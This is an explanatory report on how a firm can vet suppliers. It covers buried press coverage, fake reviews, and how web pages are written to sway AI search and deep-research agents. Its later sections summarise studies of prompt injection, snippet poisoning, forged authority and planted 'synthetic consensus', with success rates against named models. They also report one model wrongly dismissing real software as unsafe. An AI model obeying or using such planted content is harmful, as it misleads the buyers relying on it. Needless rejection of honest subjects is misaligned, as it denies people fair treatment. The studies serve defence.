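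An assessor might assume that a well-known university such as Cambridge investigates its donors before honouring them. To find out how universities do this, Cooley and colleagues wrote to the officers in charge of donations at the 24 research universities of Britain's Russell Group and 20 leading American ones. Seventeen of the British universities replied, but most of the American ones didn't, and many of those were under investigation over their reporting of foreign money. The researchers also interviewed thirteen university officers.

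The British universities each reported formally rejecting between zero and four gifts in the past year. Officers explained that they drop unsuitable donors long before a committee votes, which is plausible but hard for an outsider to check. Some British universities treated gifts of £10,000 or more as large and looked at them closely, while some in the American Ivy League set that threshold at $10 million. Gifts of up to $250,000 could pass through an American university without rigorous scrutiny. Fundraising staff often research the donors, mainly to work out how to win the gift.

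Officers also found it hard to get information about donors from outside the West. One saw an advantage in this, because if a scandal broke "we can say that we honestly did not know". The replies are few and come from staff describing their own procedures, so the real checks may be weaker than the reported ones. The London School of Economics did only minimal checks on a £1.5 million gift from a foundation controlled by the Gaddafi family, and its director resigned over the affair in 2011.

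An honour that follows a gift therefore mainly shows that the donor had the money. The valve supplier, for example, might give the local college a few thousand dollars for a workshop, and the college might then post a grateful item on its website. That item would be no better evidence than an award with an entry fee.

### Finding the traces

Each method leaves traces, and most of them are in places that an ordinary search for the subject's name doesn't reach.

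| Method | Where to look | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Planted news sites | Domain registration, other sites on the same server | Many "newspapers" with one owner |
| Backdated copies | Web archives, date the domain was registered | An article older than its site |
| False copyright or privacy complaints | Databases of takedown requests | A complainant with no link to the publisher |
| Legal threats | Archived copies, the publisher, court files | A story that vanished or softened without a correction |
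| Undisclosed Wikipedia editing | The entry's edit history | Criticism removed by an account that edits little else |
| Paid profiles | Sponsorship labels, the writer's other work | A writer with no trace outside the articles |
| Donations and honours | Gift announcements, lists of donors | An honour soon after a gift |

Site ownership exposed the Eliminalia network. Qurium (2023) traced more than 600 of the sites to one company, registered on the Caribbean island of Nevis, that used the same groups of internet addresses as Eliminalia. Then in January 2023, the public registration record of one site, computer-news.it, changed to list the director of Eliminalia's Ukrainian company as the new owner. Many owners hide their names in these records, but an agent can still compare servers, registration dates and copyright notices across the sites that praise a subject.

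The best place to start looking for removed pages is Lumen, a Harvard database of more than 25 million takedown requests. Lumen researcher Shreya Tewari found over 300 articles taken down because of false copyright complaints. Hosts and search engines contribute their requests voluntarily, so an empty result is weak evidence that nobody complained. A complaint usually gives the address of the missing page, which the assessor can look up in a web archive. Archives also help date articles, because a site's owner can print any date on an article, but an archived copy proves that the page existed by a certain day.

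Wikipedia keeps a public log of edits, and its volunteers publish their investigations of people who use several accounts to deceive. By October 2026 they had identified almost 28,000 such users, according to *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Most of these people may have nothing to do with public relations, but the logs corroborated what Portland's former employees had told reporters.

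Basic contact details are also worth checking. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes a real registered company whose fictional website presented it as a multinational oil storage business. Google's AI repeated the site's claims. The company's listed phone numbers also belonged to a baklava caterer in Houston, a taxi service near Dallas and a doctor's office. An agent would have found this in seconds by searching for each number separately, but not by reading the website more carefully.

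The assessor should also search in the languages of the places where the subject has worked. The Página 66 investigation was in Spanish, so an agent that reads only English would have missed it even before anyone took it down. Varying the search terms also helps. Reputation firms mostly work on results for the client's name, so the pump maker could add words such as "defective" or "lawsuit", or search for the owner, the street address and any former company names.

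Running all these checks would take a person hours, so it makes sense to run the automatic ones on every applicant and the rest when something looks odd. If the pump maker ran them all only when it found adverse reports, it would skip the applicants whose reports someone had buried.

### When a removal is legitimate

Many people have good reasons to want a page gone. Eliminalia's founder wrote that he started the business after removing coverage of the sexual abuse he suffered as a child. The pilot with the chihuahua-loving namesake said he wanted to remove a false, politically motivated complaint. OCCRP acknowledges that some clients were ordinary people with malicious material about them online. It says in one place that "dozens" of clients had been accused or convicted of crimes, and in another that "hundreds" had. With either figure, most of the 1,400 clients could have had no known criminal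 allegation against them.

The law protects some of these removals. People in the European Union can ask for the erasure of personal data in certain circumstances, and a search engine may have to drop a page from the results for a person's name even if the page stays online. Many countries also treat a conviction as *spent* after a set time, so the person usually no longer has to disclose it. In Britain, employers generally can't reject someone because of a spent conviction, with exceptions for jobs such as work with children. An agent that finds a spent conviction in an archive may give the employer information that the employer isn't allowed to use.

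The best way to tell a legitimate removal from laundering is to look at how it happened. A person with a good case can complain under their own name and state the real reason, such as an acquittal or a factual error. They don't need a false author, a backdated copy or a made-up official. A publisher that accepts the complaint will often leave a correction, whereas laundering tends to leave invented news in the old report's place. The subject of the report also matters, because European data protection law covers people, not companies. A privacy complaint about a report of a machine shop's late deliveries would have little basis unless the report concerned the owner personally.

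A removal alone should change the assessment only moderately. Suppose that 5% of fit suppliers and 15% of unfit ones have had a page removed (these figures are invented too). A removal then raises the chance that a supplier is unfit from 10% to 25%. A forged complaint is much stronger evidence. If 0.1% of fit suppliers and 3% of unfit ones have had one filed on their behalf, it raises that chance from 10% to about 77%.

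Even then, the supplier may not have known. Area said it had hired Eliminalia to remove content by legal means only, and a Swiss bank among the clients said it was unaware that its contractor worked with Eliminalia. These statements are self-serving, but a small firm that pays for "online reputation repair" may well not ask how it works. So the pump maker should ask the supplier about the removal and, above all, read the removed report. The removal hardly matters if an archived copy describes a dispute over cracked fittings that a court later decided in the supplier's favour, but if the fittings did crack, that bears directly on the contract regardless of who had the report removed.

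## Reading reviews, ratings and seller claims

A thirty-person machine shop may have no press coverage, but it can easily have reviews. Suppose the review site in the pump maker's search results gives the valve supplier 4.9 out of 5 stars, based on 46 reviews. The supplier could have earned that score or bought it. For more than a decade, economists have studied which businesses buy reviews. Their data are now mostly out of date, because people rather than AI wrote those reviews, but the reasons for buying them haven't changed much.

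### Who buys reviews

Fake reviews are hard to study because a good one looks real. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) found a way to measure them without identifying individual fakes. They compared the reviews of 2,931 American hotels on two travel sites in October 2011. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through its site in the previous six months, which made faking much more expensive. Travellers on the two sites might have different tastes, so better reviews on TripAdvisor don't prove that a hotel cheated. The researchers therefore tested whether the gap between a hotel's reviews on the two sites was larger where the hotel had more to gain from faking, or less to lose.

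A small owner has less to lose from faking reviews, because a large company that gets caught damages the reputation of all its hotels. Mayzlin and colleagues estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel within half a kilometre of such an independent had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had 120 reviews on the site. These estimates are differences between kinds of hotel, so the total number of fake reviews could be higher. The result for negative reviews is more convincing. TripAdvisor's users might simply like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, which could explain the extra positive reviews, but they are unlikely to dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door.

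In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) studied restaurant reviews on Yelp, whose software filters out reviews it flags as suspicious. The software had filtered about 16% of restaurant reviews, which they used as a proxy for fake ones. Restaurants were more likely to cheat when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and chains cheated less. The filter can make mistakes, but data on businesses that Yelp caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting supported the main results.

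For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021), research assistants followed private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. From October 2019 to June 2020, they identified about 1,500 products being promoted this way. On an average day in 2020 the researchers could find about 23 such groups, with around 16,000 members each. A recruit bought the product, waited about ten days and posted a detailed five-star review, often with photographs. The seller then refunded the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products the seller also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24.

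These products did not look suspicious beforehand. They averaged 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw their sellers recruiting, slightly more than competing products, and half had at least 45 reviews. Some of those stars may have come from earlier campaigns. Once recruiting began, new reviews per week roughly doubled and sales rose.

Sellers often cut prices and advertised at the same time, so the reviews might not have caused the extra sales. But in mid-March 2020 Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual, and 74 of the products happened to start buying reviews around then. Their sales ranking worsened by about 22%, while the ranking of the other products improved by about 16%.

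He et al. also calculated what a fake review costs the seller. The seller refunds the reviewer but still receives the sale price, less Amazon's commission, so the net cost is making the item plus commission, tax and PayPal's fee. Suppose two products sell for $25 in a category with an 8% commission. If one costs $15 to make, its seller needs 2.4 extra sales to pay for a fake review. If the other is better made and costs $20, its seller needs 8.1. A useful signal of quality is cheaper for good sellers than for bad ones, but fake reviews cost good sellers more.

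In the Amazon data, the share of one-star reviews rose after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, and it rose most for new products. Among products listed for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than a fifth of ratings were one star two months after it ended. These results count against some economists' argument that good sellers would buy the most reviews, to get a new product noticed, in which case fakes might do buyers little harm. Some of the customers who left one-star ratings may have been trying to correct an inflated score, but that also suggests the fakes had misled them.

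### Why the wording is a poor guide

Someone faking reviews no longer needs to recruit a person who can write, because a language model can produce convincing ones. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell real product reviews from ones written by a language model. They were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance. Language models did no better, and some did worse. People were too suspicious of praise and especially likely to believe fake negative reviews, while the models tended to classify most reviews as real and relied on superficial features such as length.

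A review's length is a bad clue to whether it is fake. The reviews that Amazon deleted in He and colleagues' data were longer on average than those it kept, but Luca and Zervas had found that Yelp was less likely to filter out long ones. Specialised detectors can do better. Meng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model trained for the task performed well, but also others in which detectors failed when the model that wrote the fakes was unknown, as it usually is to an assessor. Models newer than those in the 2025 experiments may detect fakes better, but fakers can use newer models too.

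The assessor needs to establish whether the reviewer was a real customer and whether the seller paid for the opinion. Even a perfect detector of AI writing would not show either, because an honest customer may ask a chatbot to tidy up a complaint and a paid recruit may write a false review by hand.

### What the bans change

Regulators acted against fake reviews before AI could write them. In 2012 the UK's Advertising Standards Authority told TripAdvisor to stop claiming that its reviews were "honest, real, or trusted", because some might not be genuine. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against a weight-loss supplement firm over Amazon reviews it had bought. Bans on fake reviews have since taken effect in the US, in October 2024, and in the UK, in April 2025. CUHK Business School's *Can you truly trust AI recommendations?* attributes the bans to the abundance of fake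 reviews. British government research from 2023, which Meng and colleagues cite, estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites was probably fake.

The bans should deter firms that have a name and assets in either country, but they may have less effect on sellers abroad. He and colleagues watched sellers buy reviews for 1,500 products. They found American trademark records for about 70% of the products, and 84% of those belonged to sellers in China. Buying reviews was already unlawful in the United States at the time. So the pump maker shouldn't assume that a review is genuine just because a fake one would be illegal.

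### What AI buyers do with endorsements

Fake endorsements are more useful to a seller if AI agents believe them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulated a market where some agents shopped on behalf of customers and others sold on behalf of restaurants or contractors. Each shopping agent had to find the business that offered everything its customer wanted at the lowest price. The researchers changed what some businesses wrote about themselves. Some descriptions cited invented awards, such as a mention in the Michelin guide, while others claimed 50,000 satisfied customers or warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The rest contained prompt injections, either a plain instruction to choose the business or a fake emergency alert about its rivals.

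All of this had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too, although the emergency alert had some effect on Gemini. The injected instructions often made GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, send every payment to the business that used them. The small models also paid more to businesses with invented awards or popularity. All these models are now at least a year old. Current leading models probably resist such crude claims, but a cheap screening product that runs on a small model may not.

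The experiment is weak evidence of how agents would handle subtler fakes. Many of the false claims were in capital letters and sounded like spam, unlike 46 plausible reviews from apparently different customers. Bansal and colleagues also compared each manipulated description with a plain one, so an agent could do well by ignoring all awards. That would protect the pump maker from a false certificate, but the agent would also give no weight to a real one.

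Every model had a more serious weakness, which sellers could exploit without lying. The agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The pump maker can avoid this bias by collecting all the suppliers' quotes before its agent sees any of them.

Longer lists of search results also led to worse choices. When the agents received 100 results instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. An assessor that has its agent read more results to find buried reports should check that the agent still judges each one properly.

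### Claims with money behind them

A buyer can ask a seller to risk money on a claim instead of trying to work out whether it is true. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market where GPT-4o played all the buyers and sellers. Sellers knew whether their goods were high or low quality, but buyers found out only after paying. In one version, buyers could see only each seller's past ratings. In the other, a seller could also attach a *warrant*, a deposit it would lose if a buyer challenged a false claim. A challenge cost the buyer $1, and the deposit on a claim that goods were high quality was $8.

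| What the seller does | Profit per item |
|---|---|
| Sells high quality, honestly described | $4 |
| Sells low quality, honestly described | $1 |
| Sells low quality described as high | $6 |
| Does the same with a warrant, and the buyer challenges it | −$2 |

Without warrants, sellers earn the most by lying. A liar who offers a warrant earns, on average, $6 minus $8 times the chance of a challenge, so selling high-quality goods honestly is more profitable once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false warrants. Sellers can still lie without offering a warrant, so the system also depends on buyers preferring goods that have one.

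Over five runs of each version, warrants cut the average number of falsely described goods sold from 46 to 14, even though total sales rose from 357 to 462. Sellers' profits rose by about a third and buyers' gains nearly doubled. Lei and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which AI sellers cheated human buyers less when warrants were available.

Warrants worked less well in a price war. When Lei and colleagues sent sellers messages about rivals cutting prices aggressively, there were 8 false sales with warrants and about 10 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Sellers in these tests could also talk to one another, and false sales were low even without warrants, at 7 to 10 compared with 46 in the original market. The researchers didn't separate the effect of the conversations from that of the financial pressure. They used one model and five runs per condition, so the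 direction of the results is more reliable than their size.

The pump maker could use the same idea by asking the supplier to leave a deposit with a third party for each batch of fittings. Suppose shipping a bad batch would save the supplier $4,000, and the pump maker's inspection catches half of the bad batches. The deposit must then be more than $8,000 to make cheating unprofitable. Unlike an ordinary warranty, the deposit still pays out if the supplier goes bankrupt. It works best for qualities that an inspector can measure on arrival, such as the diameter of a fitting, and less well for wear that appears after a year. It also ties up cash, which is harder for a small honest firm than for a large one.

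### False reviews from rivals

Bad reviews can be fake too. Luca and Zervas found that restaurants received more unfavourable fakes when they faced more competition, which agrees with the results for neighbouring hotels. He et al. expected few such attacks on Amazon, where a rival would have to pay the full price of the product it wanted to criticise. A fake bad review of the $25 product that costs $15 to make would cost a rival at least $25, while a fake good review would cost the product's own seller about $19. The rival's benefit is smaller by a wider margin, because customers who avoid one of fifty similar products may buy any of the other 49. Two machine shops competing for the same local contracts are more like neighbouring hotels, because a customer who avoids one may hire the other.

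Small firms are especially vulnerable. If a shop has four honest reviews that average 4.5 stars, a competitor could cut that average to 3.0 by spending ten minutes posting three false one-star reviews. An agent that rejects suppliers rated below 3.5 would then reject the shop.

The possibility of false complaints also makes real ones less informative. In an invented example, 10% of suppliers are unfit, and 30% of unfit suppliers and 5% of fit ones have a serious complaint from a real customer. Finding a complaint raises the chance that a supplier is unfit from 10% to 40%. If rivals also post false complaints about one supplier in ten, fit or unfit, finding a complaint raises the chance to only about 22%. That risk is still too high for the pump maker to accept the supplier, but low enough to justify investigating before rejecting it. The pump maker can ask the supplier for its record of the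 order, and ask the reviewer for an order number, a delivery date and the part that failed. A real customer can usually provide these details, though some will reasonably decline to share them with a stranger.

### A procedure for reading reviews

Most of the useful evidence about reviews lies outside their text, and the pump maker's agent can collect nearly all of it before reading any of them.

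1. Estimate how many reviews an honest firm of this size would have. If the supplier has forty customers and one in ten leaves a review, it should have about four. With 46, it has more reviews than customers. There may be a good explanation, such as a sideline in selling small parts online, so the buyer should ask.

2. Find out what the site requires before someone can post. Proof of purchase makes faking more expensive, but it doesn't show who paid in the end. In He and colleagues' data, 98% of the reviews that Amazon later deleted came from verified purchases, compared with 96% of those it kept.

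3. Put the reviews in date order. A burst of praise followed by one-star reviews fits a campaign that has ended, although an honest firm may also cause a burst by emailing all its customers at once. The agent should save a copy of the page and check it again later. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of the products in the study, but half of these deletions came more than 53 days after the review appeared. Recent reviews deserve extra weight, because a seller with a good record may stop protecting it. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site.

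4. Look at what else the reviewers have reviewed. Sellers who buy reviews have to use a fairly small pool of people, so their products share unusually many reviewers. A researcher who studied this network told Nautilus that it can identify such products "with high accuracy". If a dozen of the supplier's reviewers also praised the same dentist and the same phone case, they probably aren't buyers of valve fittings. Business customers are also easier to check than shoppers, since their companies should exist and have some use for the parts.

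5. Compare scores across sites, but allow for the usual difference between them. The average hotel had 3.5 stars on TripAdvisor and nearly 4 on Expedia, even though faking was easier on TripAdvisor. An agent that expected equal scores would therefore have missed some inflated ones. The pump maker should compare the supplier's gap with the gap for similar machine shops.

Suppose the checks show that 30 of the supplier's 46 reviews arrived within three weeks, from accounts that also reviewed many of the same unrelated businesses. The buyer should disregard the 4.9-star score and ask the supplier how it got the reviews. It shouldn't reject the supplier on this evidence alone, since a marketing agency, or a rival trying to get the supplier into trouble, could have bought the reviews without the supplier's knowledge. Some of the other 16 reviews may be from real customers, and the buyer can phone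 those companies to ask whether the fittings arrived on time and met the specification.

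## Searching when pages are written to sway AI systems

Sellers usually buy reviews to persuade people, but some firms now also publish web pages to persuade AI systems. These pages may have almost no human readers. If the valve supplier published such pages, the pump maker's agent would very probably find them, because so little else on the web mentions the supplier.

### From search rankings to AI answers

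An AI search tool reads several pages and writes one answer, so a high search ranking is no longer enough for a publisher. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of 45 studies, explains that generative engine optimization (GEO) also aims to get the tool to use the page, cite it and feature it prominently. The survey notes that helpful rewriting and hidden instructions both work by changing the text that a model reads. An assessor therefore can't tell honest GEO from manipulation just by noticing that someone wrote a page with AI in mind.

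Wording alone can change a ranking. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 80 brands and published six versions of one product for each, with the same specifications and almost the same price. One version had a plain description, and the other five each used a different GEO method. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok then read the pages and ranked the versions. The version using the most effective method came first for 66% to 76% of brands, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

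That advantage depended on how the test was run. When the researchers gave Gemini the links in either of two fixed orders, the same version came first for fewer than 30% of brands. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text instead of links, usually ranked it last or close to last. Another of the five methods adds statistics. An automated check found that all 80 descriptions written with this method contained numbers with no basis in the specifications, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". An honest supplier that hires a GEO consultant could end up with false claims on its website without having asked for them.

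Kong and colleagues gave the AI tools the page addresses, but a tool normally has to find a page before the wording can matter. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) criticizes many GEO tests for skipping that step, though an experiment at Cornell Tech included it.

### One comment that reaches many reports

A deep-research agent breaks a question into many web searches and writes a long report with citations. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that these searches often lead back to the same few pages, some of which anyone can add to. Running many searches therefore doesn't necessarily dilute the influence of any one page.

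In one test, three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, researched 176 questions on 11 topics, including brunch restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a cable subscription. Each topic had many versions of the same question. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where the public can post, mostly Reddit. One product-comparison video came up for 11 different questions, so someone who wants to influence the agents' reports doesn't have to guess how a user will phrase a question.

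For each topic, the researchers chose the public page that an agent retrieved most often. They intercepted the search results before they reached the agent and added about 13 words praising an invented business to that page's snippet, so they never posted anything online. In one case, they added a sentence about Sol Azteca, a made-up Mexican restaurant, to the snippet of a Reddit thread about food in Austin. The agent's report called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the thread.

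| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered snippet | Reports naming the invented business, after retrieval | Reports naming it, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The last column better shows what a promoter could expect from one edit, because the agent often didn't retrieve the altered snippet. The topic mattered too. When agents retrieved the snippet, they included an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency in no more than 30%. The researchers suspect that the model treated an unknown cryptocurrency as less credible.

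A snippet is only about 25 words long, so the 13 added words make up a large part of it. The researchers therefore also tested whole Reddit threads, adding about 130 words to the end of threads on three pages per topic. The added text was at most 4% of everything the agent retrieved, yet 30% to 53% of the reports named the invented business after retrieval. The range was 42% to 62% when they altered three snippets, so using full pages reduced the effect only a little.

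After an early draft of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognised that promoters were already targeting their forum. The researchers then tested 460 questions based on posts in such forums. Their agent named an invented supplement in only 10% of its reports, mostly because it retrieved the altered text for just a fifth or so of the questions.

All of these attacks were on open-source agents, and the main ones ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Zhang and colleagues didn't attack any commercial system, because they would have had to publish false claims on the live web. But they counted the sources two commercial agents cited for the same 176 questions. Pages from sites where the public can post made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research. Gemini's agent could therefore come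 across this kind of planted text fairly often, although the experiment didn't test how often the text would mislead it. OpenAI's agent may be much less exposed, unless it reads such pages without citing them.

### Filters that look at the text

Zhang and colleagues tried three kinds of defence. The simplest, which they tested on Co-STORM, was to block eight sites where the public can post. This stops any attack that relies on those sites. Another language model scored the quality of the reports, and the average fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers still consider the loss of sources a drawback, because the score may not reflect the first-hand experience that people share on forums. The pump maker would probably lose little by blocking forums, since few people discuss valve fittings there. But the block would also give it very little protection, because the supplier could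 make the same claims on its own website or in a paid article.

The second defence was to screen text before the agent reads it. Some older attacks used garbled text, which a filter can detect because a language model assigns it a low probability. The planted text in this experiment was more fluent than the genuine posts, so such a filter would have removed real people's comments and kept the advertising. A filter that flagged unusually fluent text would do a little better than chance, but it would also penalise people who write well. The researchers didn't test having a language model judge each snippet, but they estimated that doing so for the public sites alone would increase an agent's model calls by 7% to 11%.

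The third was to check the finished report for signs of manipulation. The researchers found that manipulated reports resembled clean reports on the same question more closely than two clean reports on the same topic resembled each other. The planted business usually takes up a sentence or two of an otherwise normal report. Someone at the pump maker who read only the report would have no reason to suspect that passage.

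### Planted evidence against hidden instructions

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares different kinds of planting across 13 language models. Its test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, each with an invented product, service or strategy to promote. The researchers replaced either the first result or the first three in a list of up to ten real search results with pages they had written. The *attack success rate* is the share of these cases in which the model recommended what the planted pages promoted, including recommendations with caveats. Without planted pages, no model ever recommended the invented product, service or strategy.

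| What the planted pages contain | Average success rate | Highest rate for any model |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to the AI, hidden in the page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| A false fact, hidden in the same way | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false claim in the search snippet, but not on the page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Forged authority: one page that looks like the work of an institution or expert | 14.2% | 27.3% |
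| Synthetic consensus: three pages of different types that agree without citing each other | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Citation chain: a forged authority, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

*Synthetic consensus* means several sources that seem to agree independently but come from one party. It worked far better than hidden text. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how developers train models. A model can learn to refuse an order it finds on a web page, but planted evidence contains no order. The model reads what looks like a study, a news report and a forum discussion, and reaches the recommendation itself. Results from Gemini 3 Flash support this explanation. The model followed an instruction hidden in a page in 2.3% of cases, while a made-up research finding hidden in the same place worked in 18.2%.

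The choice of model mattered even more than the method. Across all six kinds of planting, the success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. A company's cheaper models were often easier to mislead. The rate was 12.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 20.1% for DeepSeek's V4 Flash compared with 9.1% for V4 Pro. Newer models may do better. A buyer of a screening product should ask which model it runs on, and whether the vendor can switch to a cheaper one without telling customers.

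The researchers also varied the number of planted pages on Gemini 3 Flash. One page from a supposed consensus succeeded in 39% of cases, two in 55% and three in 77%. Repeating the same forged institutional page made almost no difference, and neither did moving three planted pages from the top of the list to the bottom. These results partly agree with earlier experiments on copied news, in which differently worded reports were especially persuasive. A filter that removes only exact duplicates would therefore miss the more effective method of planting different pages that agree.

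Some attacks that counted as failures still influenced the answer. The researchers scored each answer from 0 (matches a correct reference answer) to 1 (fully adopts the promoter's claim). In 15% of the failed citation chains, the score was at least 0.3 higher than for the same model's answer without planted pages. The figure for hidden text was under 3%, which gives a rough idea of how much answers vary anyway. Partial shifts could matter a great deal to the pump maker, because its agent returns a risk score and a small change can move a supplier across the cutoff.

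### Why resistance may not carry over to a small supplier

The two most resistant models seem to have done well for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often noted that the planted pages might be coordinated, then answered from the others. GPT-5.4-mini, which had an attack success rate of 0.8%, rarely searched more than once. Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on information from its training. That is useful for a question about password managers, but much less so for one about a thirty-person machine shop, because the model probably has no information about the shop and there may be few independent pages to use instead.

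In a smaller experiment, researchers asked GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for add-on "skills" for OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents, in ten situations where a bad choice could do serious harm. When the researchers planted three pages about an invented skill, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it and supplied the command to install it in all ten cases, while Claude never did. With only real search results, GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly, but Claude gave no useful answers and in eight cases dismissed OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe.

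A *false rejection* means turning down or marking down an honest subject because of a defence against manipulation. Claude's mistakes in this experiment seem to have been fairly specific. They disappeared when the researchers changed four of the tasks so that the skill could only read information, and didn't occur in 11 tests of other software. Still, an assessor that measured only successful attacks would have given Claude a perfect mark in both experiments. It would also give a perfect mark to an agent that rejected every supplier, even though that agent would cost the pump maker an average of $9,000 per applicant.

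### A prompt that asks for independent sources

Chen and colleagues also tested a longer prompt as a defence, which any assessor could use. It told the model to rank sources by quality, check that websites were authentic, treat web pages as possibly hostile, and find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. They tried it on three of the weaker models. The table gives success rates without and with the longer prompt.

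| Model | All attacks | Forged authority | Synthetic consensus | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% → 24.6% | 27.3% → 25.0% | 72.7% → 54.5% | 65.9% → 68.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% → 12.9% | 22.7% → 18.2% | 34.1% → 13.6% | 61.4% → 45.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% → 6.1% | 25.0% → 4.5% | 29.5% → 6.8% | 45.5% → 25.0% |

The prompt is worth using because it lowered the overall rate for all three models. (The rise for Gemini's citation chains is a single case out of 44.) But three planted pages can appear to satisfy the rule about independent sources. To follow the rule properly, a model needs some way to check whether the sources are independent.

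The software around the model can also change the result. When the researchers ran the same three models inside OpenClaw, forged authority became less effective against DeepSeek and MiniMax, but its success rate against Gemini rose from 27.3% to 59.1%. They didn't establish why. An assessor should test the complete system it plans to use, because a good score for the model alone may not apply to that system.

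SearchGEO favours the attacker by assuming that the first search for each question always returns the planted pages. In the Cornell Tech experiment, agents retrieved the altered page 57% to 76% of the time. On a competitive topic like antivirus software, a new page might never get near the top ten. The SearchGEO rates therefore describe what happens after a promoter has got pages into the search results.

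### What happens on the live web

Businesses now sell this kind of placement. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced one such operation in China. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO seller, noted which accounts published them, then looked for other accounts that promoted the same clients. They found 3,755 linked accounts on three platforms and counted about 466,000 promotional articles from the 1,985 accounts they analysed. On Bilibili, one of the platforms, the typical account had nine followers.

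Many of the articles were self-ranking lists, which compare the products in a category and rank the promoter's or its client's product first. On the network's main Bilibili accounts, articles that ranked or recommended products rose from 16% of promotional articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025. For one bicycle brand, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles, many of which named it the king in a hierarchy of "one king and four queens". Baidu's assistant repeated the hierarchy in two of three tests. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the brand's title to commercial promotion.

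Tang and colleagues asked nine AI assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, the kind of question the articles were meant to answer. Between 4.5% and 20% of the pages the assistants cited came from the network. The lower figure counts only pages by accounts the researchers had identified, and the higher includes any page that names the client, even genuine coverage. In a second set of questions, the answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brands in the same categories 68% of the time.

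These figures don't prove that the articles caused the mentions, because some clients also had genuine coverage. Clients that published more articles weren't named more often. The category mattered more, and clients appeared in nearly every answer about exam preparation but almost none about cat food. GEO sellers advertise more dependable results than this, but they do seem to have promoted themselves successfully, since 21 of 25 answers about good GEO firms named at least one that advertised through the network.

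Tests with invented topics give better evidence of cause and effect, because an AI tool can't have learned about them anywhere else. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes a test in which researchers made up ten topics and published one post about each on YouTube and on two Chinese sites, Sohu and CSDN. They then asked ten AI search tools three questions about each topic every day for a week. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited one of the posts. The tools began citing posts about nine of the topics within two days. They never did so for the tenth, apparently because they mistook its name for something else. DeepSeek cited none of the posts.

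*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) appears to describe the same research in less alarming terms. Four tools that search the English-language web cited one made-up concept within a week, but most of the other topics weren't picked up. Both accounts could be right, because two of the three publishing sites were Chinese, and so were two of the three tools that cited the posts most, Doubao and Yuanbao. A planted page may work well on tools that favour the site it is on and have no effect on others.

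Pages written to sway AI systems can also work very quickly. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Visibility for Local Business* includes a contributor's account of blogging about a Google search update that never happened. The post claimed that Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza", and Google's AI Overviews repeated the story as fact within 24 hours. The contributor needed only a personal blog to do this, though this is one person's experience.

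### Data voids

No other pages competed with those on the invented topics. Microsoft researchers call a subject a *data void* when the available information on it is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) explains how propagandists use them. When analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked ten chatbots about the well-documented massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, nine correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. But several chatbots repeated a false story that a Russian strike had killed a Danish pilot called Jepp Hansen, who didn't exist. Before the story appeared, the only person of that name to be found online was an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to America. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which sells AI companies a product to deal with this problem, but the invented-topic tests support the same conclusion.

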